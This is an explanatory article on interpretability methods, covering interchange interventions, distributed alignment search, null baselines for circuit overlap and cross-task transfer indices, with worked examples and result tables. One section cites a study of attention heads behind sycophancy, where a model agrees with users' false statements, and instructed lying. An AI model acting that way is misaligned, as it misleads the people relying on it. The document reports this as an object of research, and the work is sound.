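# Null baselines and effect sizes for claims that one mechanism serves many tasks

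## Swapping part of a model's internal state between two inputs

Mechanistic interpretability research tries to explain what a neural network does in terms of the computations inside it. In its basic experiment, called an intervention, a researcher changes an internal value while the network is running and measures the effect on the output. From such experiments, some researchers have concluded that a language model uses one mechanism for many tasks. *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models* (Boguraev, Nakai and colleagues, 2026) argues that models reuse the same grammatical mechanisms across languages. *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (Steele, Wen and Han, 2026) argues that a single mechanism keeps apart what is true, what a painting shows and what a character believes.

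In both arguments, the researchers find a small part of the model's internal state that controls the answer on one task, swap the same part between two inputs on another task, and check whether the answer changes accordingly. How much this proves depends on how large the effect is and what the score would be if the tasks shared no mechanism.

### Layers, positions and the residual stream

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Nearly all current models are transformers, which consist of a stack of layers. At each token position the model keeps a vector, or long list of numbers, called the residual stream. Every layer reads this vector and adds its result to it. Pythia-1b, a small open model that many researchers use, has 16 layers and 2,048 numbers in each vector. Inside a layer, components called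 attention heads bring information from earlier positions to later ones, and a component called the MLP processes each position separately. Information moves only from left to right, so the vector at a word never reflects later words.

*CausalGym* (Arora, Jurafsky and Potts, 2024), a benchmark for interpretability methods, describes the residual stream as a bottleneck. Anything in the input that affects the output must be present in the stream at some position in every layer, which makes the stream a natural place to intervene.

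In *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026) use the sentence openings "The key to the cabinet", which calls for "is", and "The keys to the cabinet", which calls for "are". Three words separate the noun from the verb, so the model must carry the noun's number (singular or plural) to the last position, where it makes its prediction. *Transformers converge to invariant algorithmic cores* (2026) makes this harder by giving the nearer noun the opposite number, as in "The key to the cabinets", so that a model that relied on the nearest noun would pick the wrong verb.

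An interchange intervention on the pair goes like this:

1. Run the model on the source input, "The keys to the cabinet", and record the vector at a chosen layer and position.
2. Run the model on the base input, "The key to the cabinet", as far as the same layer and position.
3. Replace all or part of the vector there with the recorded values.
4. Let the remaining layers run as usual, and read off the probabilities of "is" and "are".

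If the output moves from "is" to "are", the replaced part held something on which the verb depends.

The effect of a swap depends on its position and layer. A swap at the opening "The" does nothing, because the two runs have identical vectors until the inputs differ. A swap at the noun works in early layers but may not work in later ones, once attention heads have already copied the noun's number to later positions. Boguraev and colleagues find that, in all their models, the positions where a swap has an effect move rightwards through the sentence in higher layers.

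Many authors call this procedure activation patching. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) recommends keeping that name for the wider family of interventions, since others also use it for adding noise to a state or setting it to zero. An interchange intervention takes its new values only from running the model on a real input.

### Swapping a subspace

Replacing the entire vector, called whole-state patching, requires no training and is useful for comparison, but it carries over everything that differs between the two runs at that place. To move only one property, such as grammatical number, a researcher swaps a subspace, which is a set of directions in the space of internal states. The subspace's rank is the number of independent directions it contains. A rank-one subspace is a single direction, which usually involves all the numbers in the vector.

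Write h_b for the base vector and h_s for the source vector. Let P be a matrix whose columns are the chosen directions, each of length one and at right angles to the others (orthonormal, for short). In the notation of Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, the swap replaces h_b with

h_b + P Pᵀ (h_s − h_b)

The bracketed term is the difference between the two runs. Pᵀ measures how much of that difference lies along each direction. P turns those amounts back into a vector, which the formula adds to the base.

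Suppose the vectors have only three numbers, with base vector h_b = (1, 2, 3) and source vector h_s = (6, 2, 1), and P is the single direction (0.6, 0.8, 0). The difference h_s − h_b is (5, 0, −2), and its component along P is 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 0 = 3. The formula therefore adds 3 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) = (1.8, 2.4, 0) to h_b, which gives (2.8, 4.4, 3). This changes the component along P from the base's 2.2 to the source's 5.2 and leaves everything at right angles to P unchanged.

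Adding (0, 0, 1) as a second column raises the rank to two, and the swap also copies the source's third number, giving (2.8, 4.4, 1). At rank three the swap returns h_s, which is whole-state patching. Rank limits how much of the state a swap can carry across, so scores at different ranks are not directly comparable.

In the example, the second entry rose to 4.4, although it was 2 in both runs. A subspace swap uses only real values along the directions it swaps, but the resulting vector may be one that the model never produces on any input.

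### Matching a network to an algorithm

A swap tests a prediction derived from a simpler algorithm that the network might be implementing. *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), illustrates this with addition. Suppose that a model adds two-digit numbers by carrying the one. In the base input, 17 + 25, the units sum to 12, so the carry is 1. In the source input, 30 + 47, the carry is 0. Computing 17 + 25 with the source's carry gives 32 instead of 42. If some part of the network's state holds the carry, then swapping that part from the source run into the base run should make the network answer 32.

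Causal abstraction is the theory behind this comparison. An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network when every intervention on one of the algorithm's variables has the same effect as the matching intervention on the network. Many different algorithms can give the same answers as the network on ordinary inputs, so that agreement is not enough. Real networks seldom match an algorithm perfectly, so researchers report interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of interventions after which the network's output matches the algorithm's.

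The match depends on finding the right directions. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) shows this with a two-neuron network that computes "and". Its inputs x₁ and x₂ are 1 for true and 0 for false. The neurons' values are h₁ = 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂ and h₂ = 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂, and the answer is "true" when h₁ + h₂ exceeds 1.8. The hypothesis is that the network has one variable for each input.

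In this example, the base input is (false, true) and the source input is (true, true). Swapping the algorithm's first variable gives "true and true", or true. Swapping the network's first neuron gives 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, which is below 1.8, so the network outputs "false", apparently contradicting the hypothesis. This happens because each neuron blends both inputs, and the first input lies along the direction (0.94, 0.34). Swapping along that direction gives 0.60 + 1.28 = 1.88, so the network outputs "true", as predicted.

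There are sixteen ways to pair a base with a source in this network. On four of them the hypothesis predicts that the output changes. Scoring three possible swaps over all the pairs gives:

| What the researcher swaps | Outputs that match the algorithm (IIA) | Predicted changes that happen (flip rate) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 12 of 16 (75%) | 0 of 4 |
| The first neuron | 15 of 16 (94%) | 3 of 4 |
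| The direction (0.94, 0.34) | 16 of 16 (100%) | 4 of 4 |

An intervention that does nothing scores 75%, because on twelve pairs the algorithm's answer stays the same. The wrong alignment scores 94%. An IIA is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what doing nothing would have scored. The flip rate avoids this particular problem because it includes only items on which the hypothesis predicts that the swap will change the output, and measures the share of them on which the output changes as predicted. In the key/keys design, the hypothesis predicts that the swap will change the output to the source's verb on every pair, so the flip rate and IIA are both the share of pairs on which this happens.

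Even a perfect IIA leaves some doubt about which variable the researcher has found. Geiger and colleagues also studied BERT, an older language model, on sentence pairs where one word might entail another, as "taxi" entails "car". They found a subspace with 100% IIA for the entailment relation, but they could split it, almost without loss, into one part for the identity of the first word and one for the second. The subspace controlled the answer, but it held the identities of the two words rather than the relation between them.

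### How distributed alignment search finds the subspace

A researcher can work out the right direction by hand in a network with two neurons, but has to search for it when the internal state has 2,048 numbers. The same 2023 paper introduced distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns the directions by gradient descent, the method of repeated small corrections also used to train neural networks.

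Training starts from random directions. For each base and source pair, the researcher determines which answer the hypothesis predicts after the swap, such as "are" for the key/keys pair. The program performs the swap with the current P and computes a loss, usually cross-entropy, which is low when the model gives that answer a high probability. It then adjusts P slightly to lower the loss, keeping the columns orthonormal, and goes on to the next pairs. The model's own weights stay frozen.

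Papers often describe the swap as rotating the vector, replacing its first few coordinates with the source's rotated coordinates, and rotating back, which gives the same result. In the three-number example, the base's rotated coordinates are (2.2, −0.4, 3). Replacing the first with the source's 5.2 and rotating back gives (2.8, 4.4, 3) again.

DAS can't change how the model works, because the weights are frozen, but it can search a very large number of directions for one that pushes the output the right way. Nothing in the loss requires that the model itself use that direction. The training set is often small compared with the number of adjustable values, so held-out test items are essential. Arora and colleagues trained on 400 pairs per task and tested on 100 others, while a single direction in Pythia-1b has 2,048 adjustable values. On the original paper's main task, judging whether two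 pairs of objects are alike in being equal or unequal, DAS reached 100% IIA and a brute-force search over groups of neurons reached 60%, but these scores are the best of three runs and were measured on the training data.

Training details differ between studies. Boguraev and colleagues train a single direction for 100 steps on batches of four pairs. Steele and colleagues use about 150 steps with batches of sixteen, and try several ranks. *The Geometry of Metaphor* (2026) uses 1,000 steps and a loss that rewards a larger gap between the two answers' scores. Boundless DAS, a variant, learns the rank along with the directions.

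Swapping a large subspace can still fail. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) applied Boundless DAS to the carry in addition, on two versions of a model. The learned subspaces took up about half of the state's dimensions. On new problems, the swap produced the exact predicted answer only 1.6% of the time in one version and 12.5% in the other. Mueller and colleagues had more success with the carry in Llama-3.1 8B, where DAS reached 65% at the best layer.

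In 2026, three years after its introduction, DAS was still the standard tool for this kind of work. In the 2025 benchmark by Mueller and colleagues, it did best overall at locating an algorithm's variables inside language models. The studies of metaphor, grammar and belief above use it. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026) also uses it to trace how models choose pronouns, and *Causal Drawbridges* (2026) uses it to study which sentence structures block a grammatical dependency.

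### Measuring a swap in log odds

IIA and flip rate only count successes, so a swap that raises the probability of "are" from 3% to 49% counts as a failure, while one that raises it to 51% counts as a success. Tanyel and Ayvaz also note that once the output favours the source's answer, pushing it further leaves the count unchanged. Definitions of success differ between papers too. Tanyel and Ayvaz count a success when the source's answer becomes more probable than the base's, whereas in the carry study with the 1.6% result, a success required the exact predicted number, which is a much stricter test.

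The log-odds score keeps the size of the effect. Let

z = log [ p(source's answer) / p(base's answer) ]

on the base input. The score is z after the swap minus z before it. Zero means no effect, and each additional unit multiplies the odds by about 2.7. This is the measure that Arora and colleagues call the log odds-ratio.

Yao and colleagues report the same quantity with the sign reversed, as the log odds of the base's verb over the source's. In Pythia-1b it averages +3.48 before any intervention, or roughly 32 to 1 for the correct verb. They then used DAS to find one direction in the 256-number output of a single attention head and swapped only that. The average fell to −1.50, or about 4.5 to 1 for the other verb. This shift of 4.98 is about 71% of the 6.96 produced by changing the noun in the sentence itself. Swapping the head's other 255 directions left the average at +3.71, slightly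 further from the source's verb than before. These results are good evidence that one direction carries the noun's grammatical number for this head and this kind of sentence.

### From transfer to a shared mechanism

Testing whether one mechanism serves many tasks requires a second task. Steele and colleagues trained a subspace on sentences such as "If things were different, the flower would be white", where swapping it between two inputs changes which colour the model reports. Without further training, the same subspace also controlled the reported colour in sentences about what Alice believes and what was true yesterday. Boguraev and colleagues do the same with languages, training in one and testing in the others.

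The inference runs as follows. A subspace trained on task A also controls the output on task B. Had the model used separate mechanisms for the two tasks, a subspace fitted to A would have had no such control over B. So A and B share a mechanism. The second step carries most of the weight, and there are at least four ways in which it can be false:

- Chance: swapping any subspace of that rank, trained or not, might move the output on task B about as often.
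- Overfitting: with thousands of adjustable numbers, the training may have found directions that produce the predicted answers without matching any variable in the model, and a sufficiently flexible map can align any network with any algorithm.
- Shared output words: if both tasks have the same possible answers, the subspace may simply push the model towards a particular word, such as "blue" or "are".
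- An unused route: the swap may drive the output along a path that the model leaves idle when it processes ordinary text.

Which of these is most serious depends on the experiment. The third is an obvious worry for the colour tasks, because they share their answer words. The words differ between languages, but Boguraev and colleagues raise a similar worry. Their sentences are translations of one another, so a subspace might have captured matching words across languages instead of a grammatical property.

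## Deciding what is claimed to be shared: components, subspace or operation

The claim that two tasks share a mechanism can mean at least three things. The tasks may depend on the same components, such as attention heads. The model may keep the relevant information for both tasks in the same subspace. Or the model may perform the same operation in both, turning the same input values into the same output values, wherever in the network this happens.

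Tasks can share components, a subspace or an operation without sharing the other two. Pandey (2026), in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, studied the attention heads that respond to false statements, including when a user makes the statement and the model goes along with it (sycophancy). In five models, many of the same heads also respond to contested opinions, which have no factual answer. But for opinions, they write to the residual stream in a direction nearly orthogonal to the one they use for facts (cosine below 0.14). Whether the tasks appear to share a mechanism therefore depends on whether one compares heads or subspaces.

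It helps to choose the claim before running the test, because each claim needs its own null baseline, which is the score the same procedure gets when the thing claimed is absent. For a subspace, the baseline comes from swapping random subspaces of the same rank. For heads and operations, the right comparison is less obvious.

### The same attention heads

Researchers use the word circuit for a set of components, and often the connections between them, that together produce some behaviour. The best-known comparison of circuits across tasks comes from Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*. They worked with GPT2-Medium, an older OpenAI model with 384 attention heads, and two tasks that look unrelated:

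- Indirect object identification: after a sentence about Matthew and Robert, the model reads "Robert gave a ring to" and should continue with "Matthew".
- Coloured objects: the model reads that a table holds a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and should give the colour of the pencil.

They used path patching, a form of interchange intervention that swaps one head's output and lets the change reach only a chosen destination, such as the final output or a later head. Working backwards from the output, they found similar steps in both tasks. Some heads detect a repeated word ("Robert", or "pencil"). Others use the repetition to direct the "mover heads", which copy a word from the text into the answer. The tasks differ in the middle step. In the names task, three inhibition heads steer the movers away from the repeated name, and another head directly lowers that name's probability.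 In the coloured objects task, three different heads steer the movers towards the right object.

The other 25 heads are common to both circuits. That is 25 of the 32 heads that appear in either one, or 78%.

Merullo and colleagues also ran an intervention, which gives better evidence about function than the overlap does. GPT2-Medium answers only 49.6% of the coloured-objects questions correctly, although it always picks one of the three colours on the table. When the researchers forced the three inhibition heads and the name-lowering head to attend to the two wrong colours, accuracy rose to 93.7%, and the mover heads paid less attention to those colours, as expected from the names circuit. Some of this gain is unsurprising, because the researchers used the right answer to choose which colours to suppress. The result is good evidence that these heads can do the same job in both tasks, but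 not that the model uses them that way on coloured objects without the intervention.

### How much overlap to expect

Suppose two circuits each contain 30 heads, drawn at random from the same 384. Each head in one circuit has a 30/384 chance of also being in the other, so on average they share 30 × 30/384, or about 2.3 heads. They share seven or more only about once in 200 draws. An overlap of 25 is far more than chance would plausibly produce.

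In general, two random sets of K heads out of N share K²/N heads on average. Many papers instead report the Jaccard index, the number of shared items divided by the number that appear in either set. Its chance value is about K/(2N − K), or 0.04 in this example. *Rewired or Gated?* (2026) compares circuits before and after instruction tuning, and takes exact probabilities from the hypergeometric distribution, which describes drawing without replacement.

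The pool of heads and the rule for selecting from it both affect comparisons of head overlap. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) compares the top 16 heads for different samples of a copying task in Pythia-410M. It excludes "sink" heads, which put most of their attention on a token irrelevant to the task. This raises the random baseline from the 0.02 that all 384 heads would give to between 0.03 and 0.07. In *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026), many heads had exactly the same score. Head overlap was high when the program broke ties in a fixed order and fell sharply when it broke them at random.

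Two tasks can easily share more heads than chance predicts, even when chance is calculated carefully, because some heads matter for nearly everything a model does. In Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model with 208 heads, Pandey took the top 15 heads for each task, a number chosen so that random sets would share about one. Sycophancy and judging false statements share 13. When Pandey replaced the second task with one that involved no judgement of correctness, the overlap was still 5. Random sets would share that many only about once in 500 draws, so someone testing only against chance would conclude that this pair shares a mechanism too.

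Overlap between unrelated tasks is therefore the better null. Pandey finds that sentiment and topic tasks reach 4 to 7 times the chance level, compared with 12 to 25 times for tasks that involve correctness. The overlap of 13 shared heads is still above the range for unrelated tasks, but the 6 heads that sycophancy shares with instructed lying in the same model are within it, at 5.5 times chance. The case that those two tasks share a circuit in that model has to rest on Pandey's other evidence, mainly that individual connections between heads have very similar effects in both tasks.

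The 78% can be compared with the overlaps for two less related tasks that Merullo and colleagues also analysed: completing "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year, and naming capital cities. They report that the year task shares 17% of its components with the names task and 22% with coloured objects, and that the capitals task shares 25% with each. But at least half the components in these two circuits are MLPs, which the original two circuits don't include. If only attention heads are counted, the year task shares 3 of 9 with the names task (33%) and 4 of 9 with coloured objects (44%), and the capitals task shares 4 of 7 with each (57%). By the same count, 25 of the 29 heads in the names circuit (86%) are also in the coloured-objects circuit. This is still the largest overlap, but its margin over the less related tasks is much smaller than its margin over chance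 (about 8%), and the counts are small.

### Consistent but not specific

Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, measured overlap between unrelated tasks much more thoroughly. They used six tasks, including two-digit addition, Boolean logic, the names task and school science questions, and five models with up to 4 billion parameters. For each of 1,000 examples per task, they scored every attention head and MLP block and kept the top tenth. A task's circuit consists of the components kept in at least half its examples. They ran the whole procedure with each of two scoring methods, EAP-IG and RelP, which both use gradients to estimate the effect of patching each component.

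The circuits were consistent within a task. In the median case, the task's circuit covered 88.6% of an example's top components under EAP-IG and 78.4% under RelP. To see whether they were also specific, Li and Subramani ablated them, setting the components' outputs to zero, and compared the damage from removing a task's own circuit with the average damage from removing another task's circuit:

| Circuit made of | Scoring method | Share of an example's top units that the task circuit covers (median) | Extra accuracy lost when the circuit is the task's own (points) |
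|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks | EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.7 |
| Heads and MLP blocks | RelP | 78.4% | 5.4 |
| Individual MLP neurons | EAP-IG | 3.9% | 29.4 |
| Individual MLP neurons | RelP | 4.5% | 26.8 |

At the level of heads and MLP blocks, removing the addition circuit harms performance on science questions about as much as removing the science-question circuit does. Neuron circuits are specific, but few of the neurons recur from one example to the next.

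Ablation needs its own null baseline, because removing any tenth of a model does damage. Li and Subramani compared removing each circuit with removing a random set of the same size and the same mix of heads and MLP blocks, and removing the circuit did more harm in most cases. This control shows that a circuit matters, but showing that it matters to one task in particular requires a comparison with other tasks.

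Under EAP-IG, the circuits for two different tasks have an average Jaccard index of 0.56, while two random subsets, each a tenth of the model, would score about 0.05. The circuits that the two scoring methods find for the same task have an index of only 0.23, so changing the method altered the circuit more than changing the task did.

Part of the overlap is almost unavoidable. In the two Gemma models, the circuits for Boolean logic and the names task are identical under EAP-IG. But each model has only 26 MLP blocks, and a typical circuit contains about 22 of them, so any two such circuits must share at least 18. A random baseline that ignores component type would not account for this.

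Li and Subramani argue that earlier work, including that of Merullo and colleagues, does not distinguish a shared algorithm from components that every task needs. They also consider a more favourable reading, in which models build general-purpose components and reuse them. That may well be right, but then addition and science questions also share a mechanism, and we learn nothing about a particular pair of tasks from the claim that they share one.

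The most useful unrelated task for comparison has the same answer format as the tasks in the claim but should not need the mechanism. Under RelP, the circuits for multiple-choice colour questions and multiple-choice science questions overlap by 0.46 to 0.86, and the shared format is a likely cause. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) acknowledges a similar problem in its comparison of symbolic and natural-language prompts. Both kinds of prompt call for a yes or no, so heads that work on both may only be processing the answer.

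### Different circuits that do the same thing

Low overlap is just as hard to interpret. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) kept the task fixed and varied only how common the words were in the training data. The model reads a random sequence such as A B C D, then some other words, then A B C, and should continue with D. The researchers used four word-frequency bands plus a mixed condition, and extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models. Their extraction method, ACDC, removes connections one at a time and leaves out of the circuit those whose removal barely changes the output.

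In the largest model, Pythia-1.4B, circuits from different bands had a Jaccard index of only 0.37, but two circuits extracted from fresh samples of the same band scored only 0.39. The low overlap between bands is therefore little evidence that the model copies rare and common words in different ways. Across the five models, the gap between same-band and different-band overlap was statistically reliable but tiny, at 0.013 to 0.032. Measuring this gap required repeated extractions from the same band.

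Bayat Makou and colleagues then tested whether the differences had any effect by adding the connections that appeared in only one band's circuits to the core that appeared in every condition. Accuracy on the other bands rose 81% to 97% as much as on the band the connections came from, while adding the same number of random connections raised accuracy by only 1 to 3 percentage points. In the four larger models, connections found in at least three of the five conditions recovered 99% of the accuracy that the core alone lacked.

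They also swapped internal states between bands, and the output followed the source at least 94% of the time in the four larger models. This is weaker evidence, because patching the whole state at the answer position may just copy over a finished answer, however the model arrived at it.

A test that finds no difference is only convincing if it could have found one. The researchers trained small transformers on a task with two rules, copying from the prompt or answering from memory, and confirmed by direct ablation that the rules relied on different components. The same pipeline detected the difference in both structure and performance. For the copying task in Pythia, the smallest same-band advantage it could reliably detect was roughly 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points, and it did not test for differences between token positions or between features inside a component.

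Structural differences between circuits can matter. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) compares circuits in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for two variants of a task about which attribute belongs to which entity. The circuits had a Jaccard index of 0.46. On one variant, its own circuit reproduced 93% of the model's behaviour, while the other variant's circuit reproduced only 39%. Transfer also failed in the opposite direction. In a separate study of Pythia-1B, circuits for different frequency bands had almost the same overlap, 0.47, yet averaged 90% accuracy on each other's bands and 93% on their own. The two studies select connections differently, so the overlaps are not strictly comparable, but running each circuit on the other's inputs is a much better test of whether they compute the same thing than measuring overlap alone.

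### The same operation

Chen, Zhang and Feng (2026), in *Latent Assembly*, compare computations directly instead of inferring them from location. They learn one map that reads a compact state z from the residual stream at one point, and another that writes a state back without replacing unrelated information. They look for a rule O such that, when they write z at an earlier point and let the model run, the state they read at a later point is close to O(z). Two stretches of computation count as the same operation if they follow the same rule, even if they use different layers and heads.

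Their shared-versus-separate test works as follows:

1. Record the states before and after each of two stretches of computation.
2. Fit one rule to both, and also fit a separate rule to each.
3. Compare the errors on held-out data. If the single rule predicts as well as the pair, the operation is the same.

Two separate rules have more parameters than one, so the test doesn't favour sharing. But a single flexible rule could still pass by making different predictions depending on which stretch a state came from. A further check, the matched-input guard, therefore requires the shared rule to make the same prediction for the same state in both stretches.

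To check whether this works, Chen and colleagues used networks whose operations they knew, built with Tracr, a compiler that turns a written program into the weights of a transformer. They compared twelve stretches of computation, each of which rearranged a sequence by one of six rules, such as reversing it. Three of the rules occurred several times, in programs that computed the sequence length in different ways, and the other three occurred once each. The test correctly classified all 66 pairs of stretches as the same operation or different ones. Using one rule for both stretches added an error of 0.0000 when the operations were the same and at least 0.2689 when they were different.

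A classifier based on the overlap of attention heads got 33 of the 66 pairs right. Since three of the rules occurred only once, at least 54 of the pairs must be different, so always answering "different" would have got at least 54 right. Head overlap was misleading in these networks. However, they are much tidier than trained models, and a real model is unlikely to give an error of exactly zero.

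The rules also predicted the results of applying operations in sequence. The researchers learned rotations and reflections of a square separately, then chained them in ten new combinations from eight starting positions. All 80 results were correct. Reversing the order gave the right result only for the four combinations in which order makes no difference.

A model may contain a state that follows the right rule without using that state. Chen and colleagues built two transformers with identical behaviour. In one, the later computation reads the state that the researchers had identified, while in the other, the bypass network, it reads a duplicate. Changing the identified state moved the output as predicted in 64 of 64 cases in the first network and 0 of 64 in the bypass network. Researchers could not have told the two networks apart by observing them on ordinary inputs.

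### SELECT and LOAD in trained models

Chen and colleagues then studied three open models, Qwen2.5-14B, Gemma-4-12B and Llama-3.1-8B. Each model had to look something up in a table of people, and the hypothesis was that the model first picks a record (SELECT) and then retrieves the requested field from it (LOAD).

In one example, the source prompt asks for Alice's job and the base prompt, with a different table, asks for Bob's city. When the researchers moved the state that follows SELECT from the source to the base, the model gave Alice's city from the base prompt's table. This happened every time in Qwen and Gemma and 83% of the time in Llama. If the state held the answer, the model would have given Alice's job, so the state specifies which record to read rather than holding its contents.

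The next table gives the success rates of the learned rules. "Recompilation" means rebuilding the reference to a record in one context and installing it in another, where the model has to complete the task with the new context's content.

| Model and type of data | SELECT | LOAD | Best control for LOAD | Recompilation | Best control for recompilation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, numbers | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.14 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
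| Qwen, text | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.13 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Gemma, text | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.07 | 0.95 | 0.31 |
| Llama, text | 0.71 | 0.93 | 0.03 | 0.60 | 0.05 |

Gemma's 0.31 is the success rate of a matched random control, which should carry no information about the right record. Subtracting it from Gemma's raw score of 0.95 leaves a margin of 0.64 for the learned reference. Llama's margin is 0.55, so the two models are closer in margin than in raw score.

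When the researchers fed SELECT's predicted output into LOAD, they rescaled the result so that 0 is a baseline and 1 is a reference score. On numbers, Qwen scores 0.82 and Llama 0.63. Llama has the lower rescaled score even though the chain raised its raw score much more, from a baseline of 0 to 0.598, compared with 0.945 to 0.990 for Qwen.

The most relevant result for a claim about many tasks is that LOAD carries over to new fields. A rule learned in Qwen on birth city, former job, age and weekly hours succeeded 75% of the time on current city, 60% on current job and 93% on commute time, while no control succeeded more than 20% of the time. These are good scores, but the new fields closely resemble the training fields.

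Chen and colleagues also checked whether the trained models use these subspaces. They took pairs of prompts with different answers and swapped only the subspace. In Qwen and Gemma, the answer switched 89% to 99% of the time. When they swapped everything except the subspace, it switched at most 0.6% of the time. A duplicate elsewhere in the same state, as in the bypass network, would have changed the answer in this second test.

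### Linking operations from different tasks

The most ambitious experiment joins three operations, LOAD, ADD and COMPARE, each learned on a separate task. The new task is to look up a sensor reading, add a correction and compare the result with a threshold. The researchers trained nothing on this task, but they needed a translation step between operations, which they fitted on the original tasks. Copying the raw state from one operation to the next failed on every link they tested, so these operations can pass values to one another but store them in different formats.

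The full chain was right 81% of the time in both Qwen and Gemma, while the best control reached 31%. When COMPARE received its correct input state directly, the scores were 90% in Qwen and 80% in Gemma. Pointing LOAD at a different sensor changed the answer to the one implied by that sensor 99% of the time in Qwen and 92% in Gemma. When the corrected reading exactly matched the threshold, Qwen's chain was right only 42% of the time, which suggests that the numbers are slightly inaccurate by the time they are compared.

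The chain shows that separately learned operations can work together on a new task, but not that a model combines them this way by itself, because a program outside the model invokes each operation in turn. Both models scored 100% with the steps written out, but were right only about a third of the time when they had to answer directly.

The studies in this section support quite different claims, depending on the kind of evidence:

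| Evidence | Claim it can support | Comparison it needs |
|---|---|---|
| The same heads rank highest on both tasks | The tasks use the same components | Unrelated tasks with the same answer format; random sets matched for size, type and layer |
| Removing one task's circuit harms the other task | The other task depends on those components | Removing unrelated tasks' circuits; matched random sets |
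| The circuits differ | None alone; different computations if each circuit also fails on the other's inputs | Repeated extractions from the same data |
| A subspace trained on one task controls the other | The tasks use the same subspace | Random subspaces of the same rank |
| One rule predicts both computations as well as two rules do | The tasks use the same operation | Pairs known to differ; the matched-input guard |
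| Swapping the subspace changes the answer, and swapping everything else does not | The model itself uses the subspace | A network with a known bypass |

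## Training a subspace on one task and testing it on others

Steele and colleagues' study of paintings, beliefs, past times and hypotheticals is a good worked example. It reports most of the numbers that a transfer test needs, and some of its results are hard to reconcile with the claim of one mechanism.

Their question comes from linguistics. "Alice believes the flower is green" sets up a context in which the flower's colour can differ from its real one, and so do phrases like "in the painting" and "yesterday". Formal semantics, which describes meaning with logic, treats these contexts separately because they allow different inferences. The linguist Gilles Fauconnier argued that they all involve one operation, in which a speaker opens a "mental space" and attaches values to the things in it.

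Steele and colleagues conclude that language models work roughly as Fauconnier described. On their account, a "value slot" stores each colour and a "router" selects which space's colour the model gives. They claim that every kind of space uses the same router, meaning that they share a subspace.

### The items and the models

Each item gives one object two different colours out of blue, green, red and brown. One sentence states the object's real colour ("In reality, the cup is blue") and another states its colour in the alternative space ("In the painting, the cup is green"), in random order. The text then mentions the object again without naming a space ("Consider the cup"), and the researchers check which colour the model would give.

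Nine kinds of phrase, called builders, open the alternative space: painting, movie, dream, belief, reported speech, past, yesterday, hypothetical and possibility. General knowledge about cups doesn't help with any of them, and because the order is random, a model can't succeed by always repeating the latest colour. The *Mental Spaces Corpus* (Steele, 2026) contains a similar set of items, which shows the design but is not the exact data behind the results.

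The three models, Qwen2.5-3B, Pythia-2.8b and Falcon3-3B, come from different developers and have about 3 billion parameters each. Before any swap, the researchers trained a classifier on the residual stream at this final mention of the object. In Qwen, it recovered the real colour 96% of the time and the painting's colour 94% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. Both colours can therefore be decoded at that position, but nine separate mechanisms could produce the same result, so testing the claim of one router requires an intervention.

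### Training the subspace and choosing the layer

Without intervention, the model answers the neutral mention with the real colour. The swap is meant to make it give the alternative colour instead. The source inputs open only one space and don't repeat the colour next to the answer, because the model might otherwise copy it.

For the main transfer test, Steele and colleagues used DAS to learn a rank-eight subspace. They trained it for about 150 steps on 160 to 240 items, so each item appeared roughly ten to fifteen times. The training target was the colour belonging to the source's space.

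They swapped at layer 34 of 36 in Qwen because an early scan had shown the largest effect there. In the other two models they chose the layer by depth, a little under 60% of the way up, which gave layer 19 of 32 in Pythia and layer 13 of 22 in Falcon3. They chose layer 34 before running the transfer tests, so they did not select it for how well it transferred. But the depth rule would have put the Qwen swap near layer 21.

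A few attention heads write the colours into the model's output, and in Qwen these are in layers 31 to 33. Steele and colleagues say they swap at or before this stage in every model, but by their own numbers the swap in Qwen comes after it. By then, the state may already hold the colour the model is about to give, and a swap could replace that answer without affecting the choice of space. Juan, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues (2026) warn more generally in *Beyond the Readout* that two tasks with the same possible answers look alike in late layers simply because the model is preparing the same words. This objection is weakest for Falcon3, where the swap comes at least six layers before the heads that write the colours.

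### From a matrix of scores to one index

Repeating the transfer test for five builders gives a five-by-five matrix. Each row corresponds to a source task, on which the researchers trained a subspace, and each column to a target task, on which they tested it. The five cells on the diagonal are within-task scores, and the other twenty measure transfer.

Even a random subspace will change some answers, and even the right one may not change them all, so the transfer index rescales the raw score:

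transfer index = (cross-task score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The floor is the flip rate for a random subspace of the same rank, and the ceiling is the within-task flip rate. An index of 0 means the trained subspace does no better on the new task than a random one, and 1 means it does as well there as on its own task. When the ceiling is 1.00, as it was in all three models, the index is also the fraction by which the trained subspace lowers the random subspace's failure rate. If swaps fail on 63% of items with the random subspace and 17% with the trained one, the index is 46/63, or 0.73.

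Steele and colleagues decided in advance that an index of at least 0.7 would count as "causal unification", and that a lower score well above the floor would count as partial. On their project page they call this threshold pre-registered, which usually implies a dated public record, but in the paper they say only that they fixed it in advance.

| Model | Transfer index | Range of the index over three seeds | Range of the cross-task flip rate |
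|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.73 | 0.67 to 0.78 | 0.81 to 0.85 |
| Pythia-2.8b | 0.885 | 0.882 to 0.889 | 0.915 to 0.916 |
| Falcon3-3B | 0.711 | 0.662 to 0.741 | 0.792 to 0.843 |

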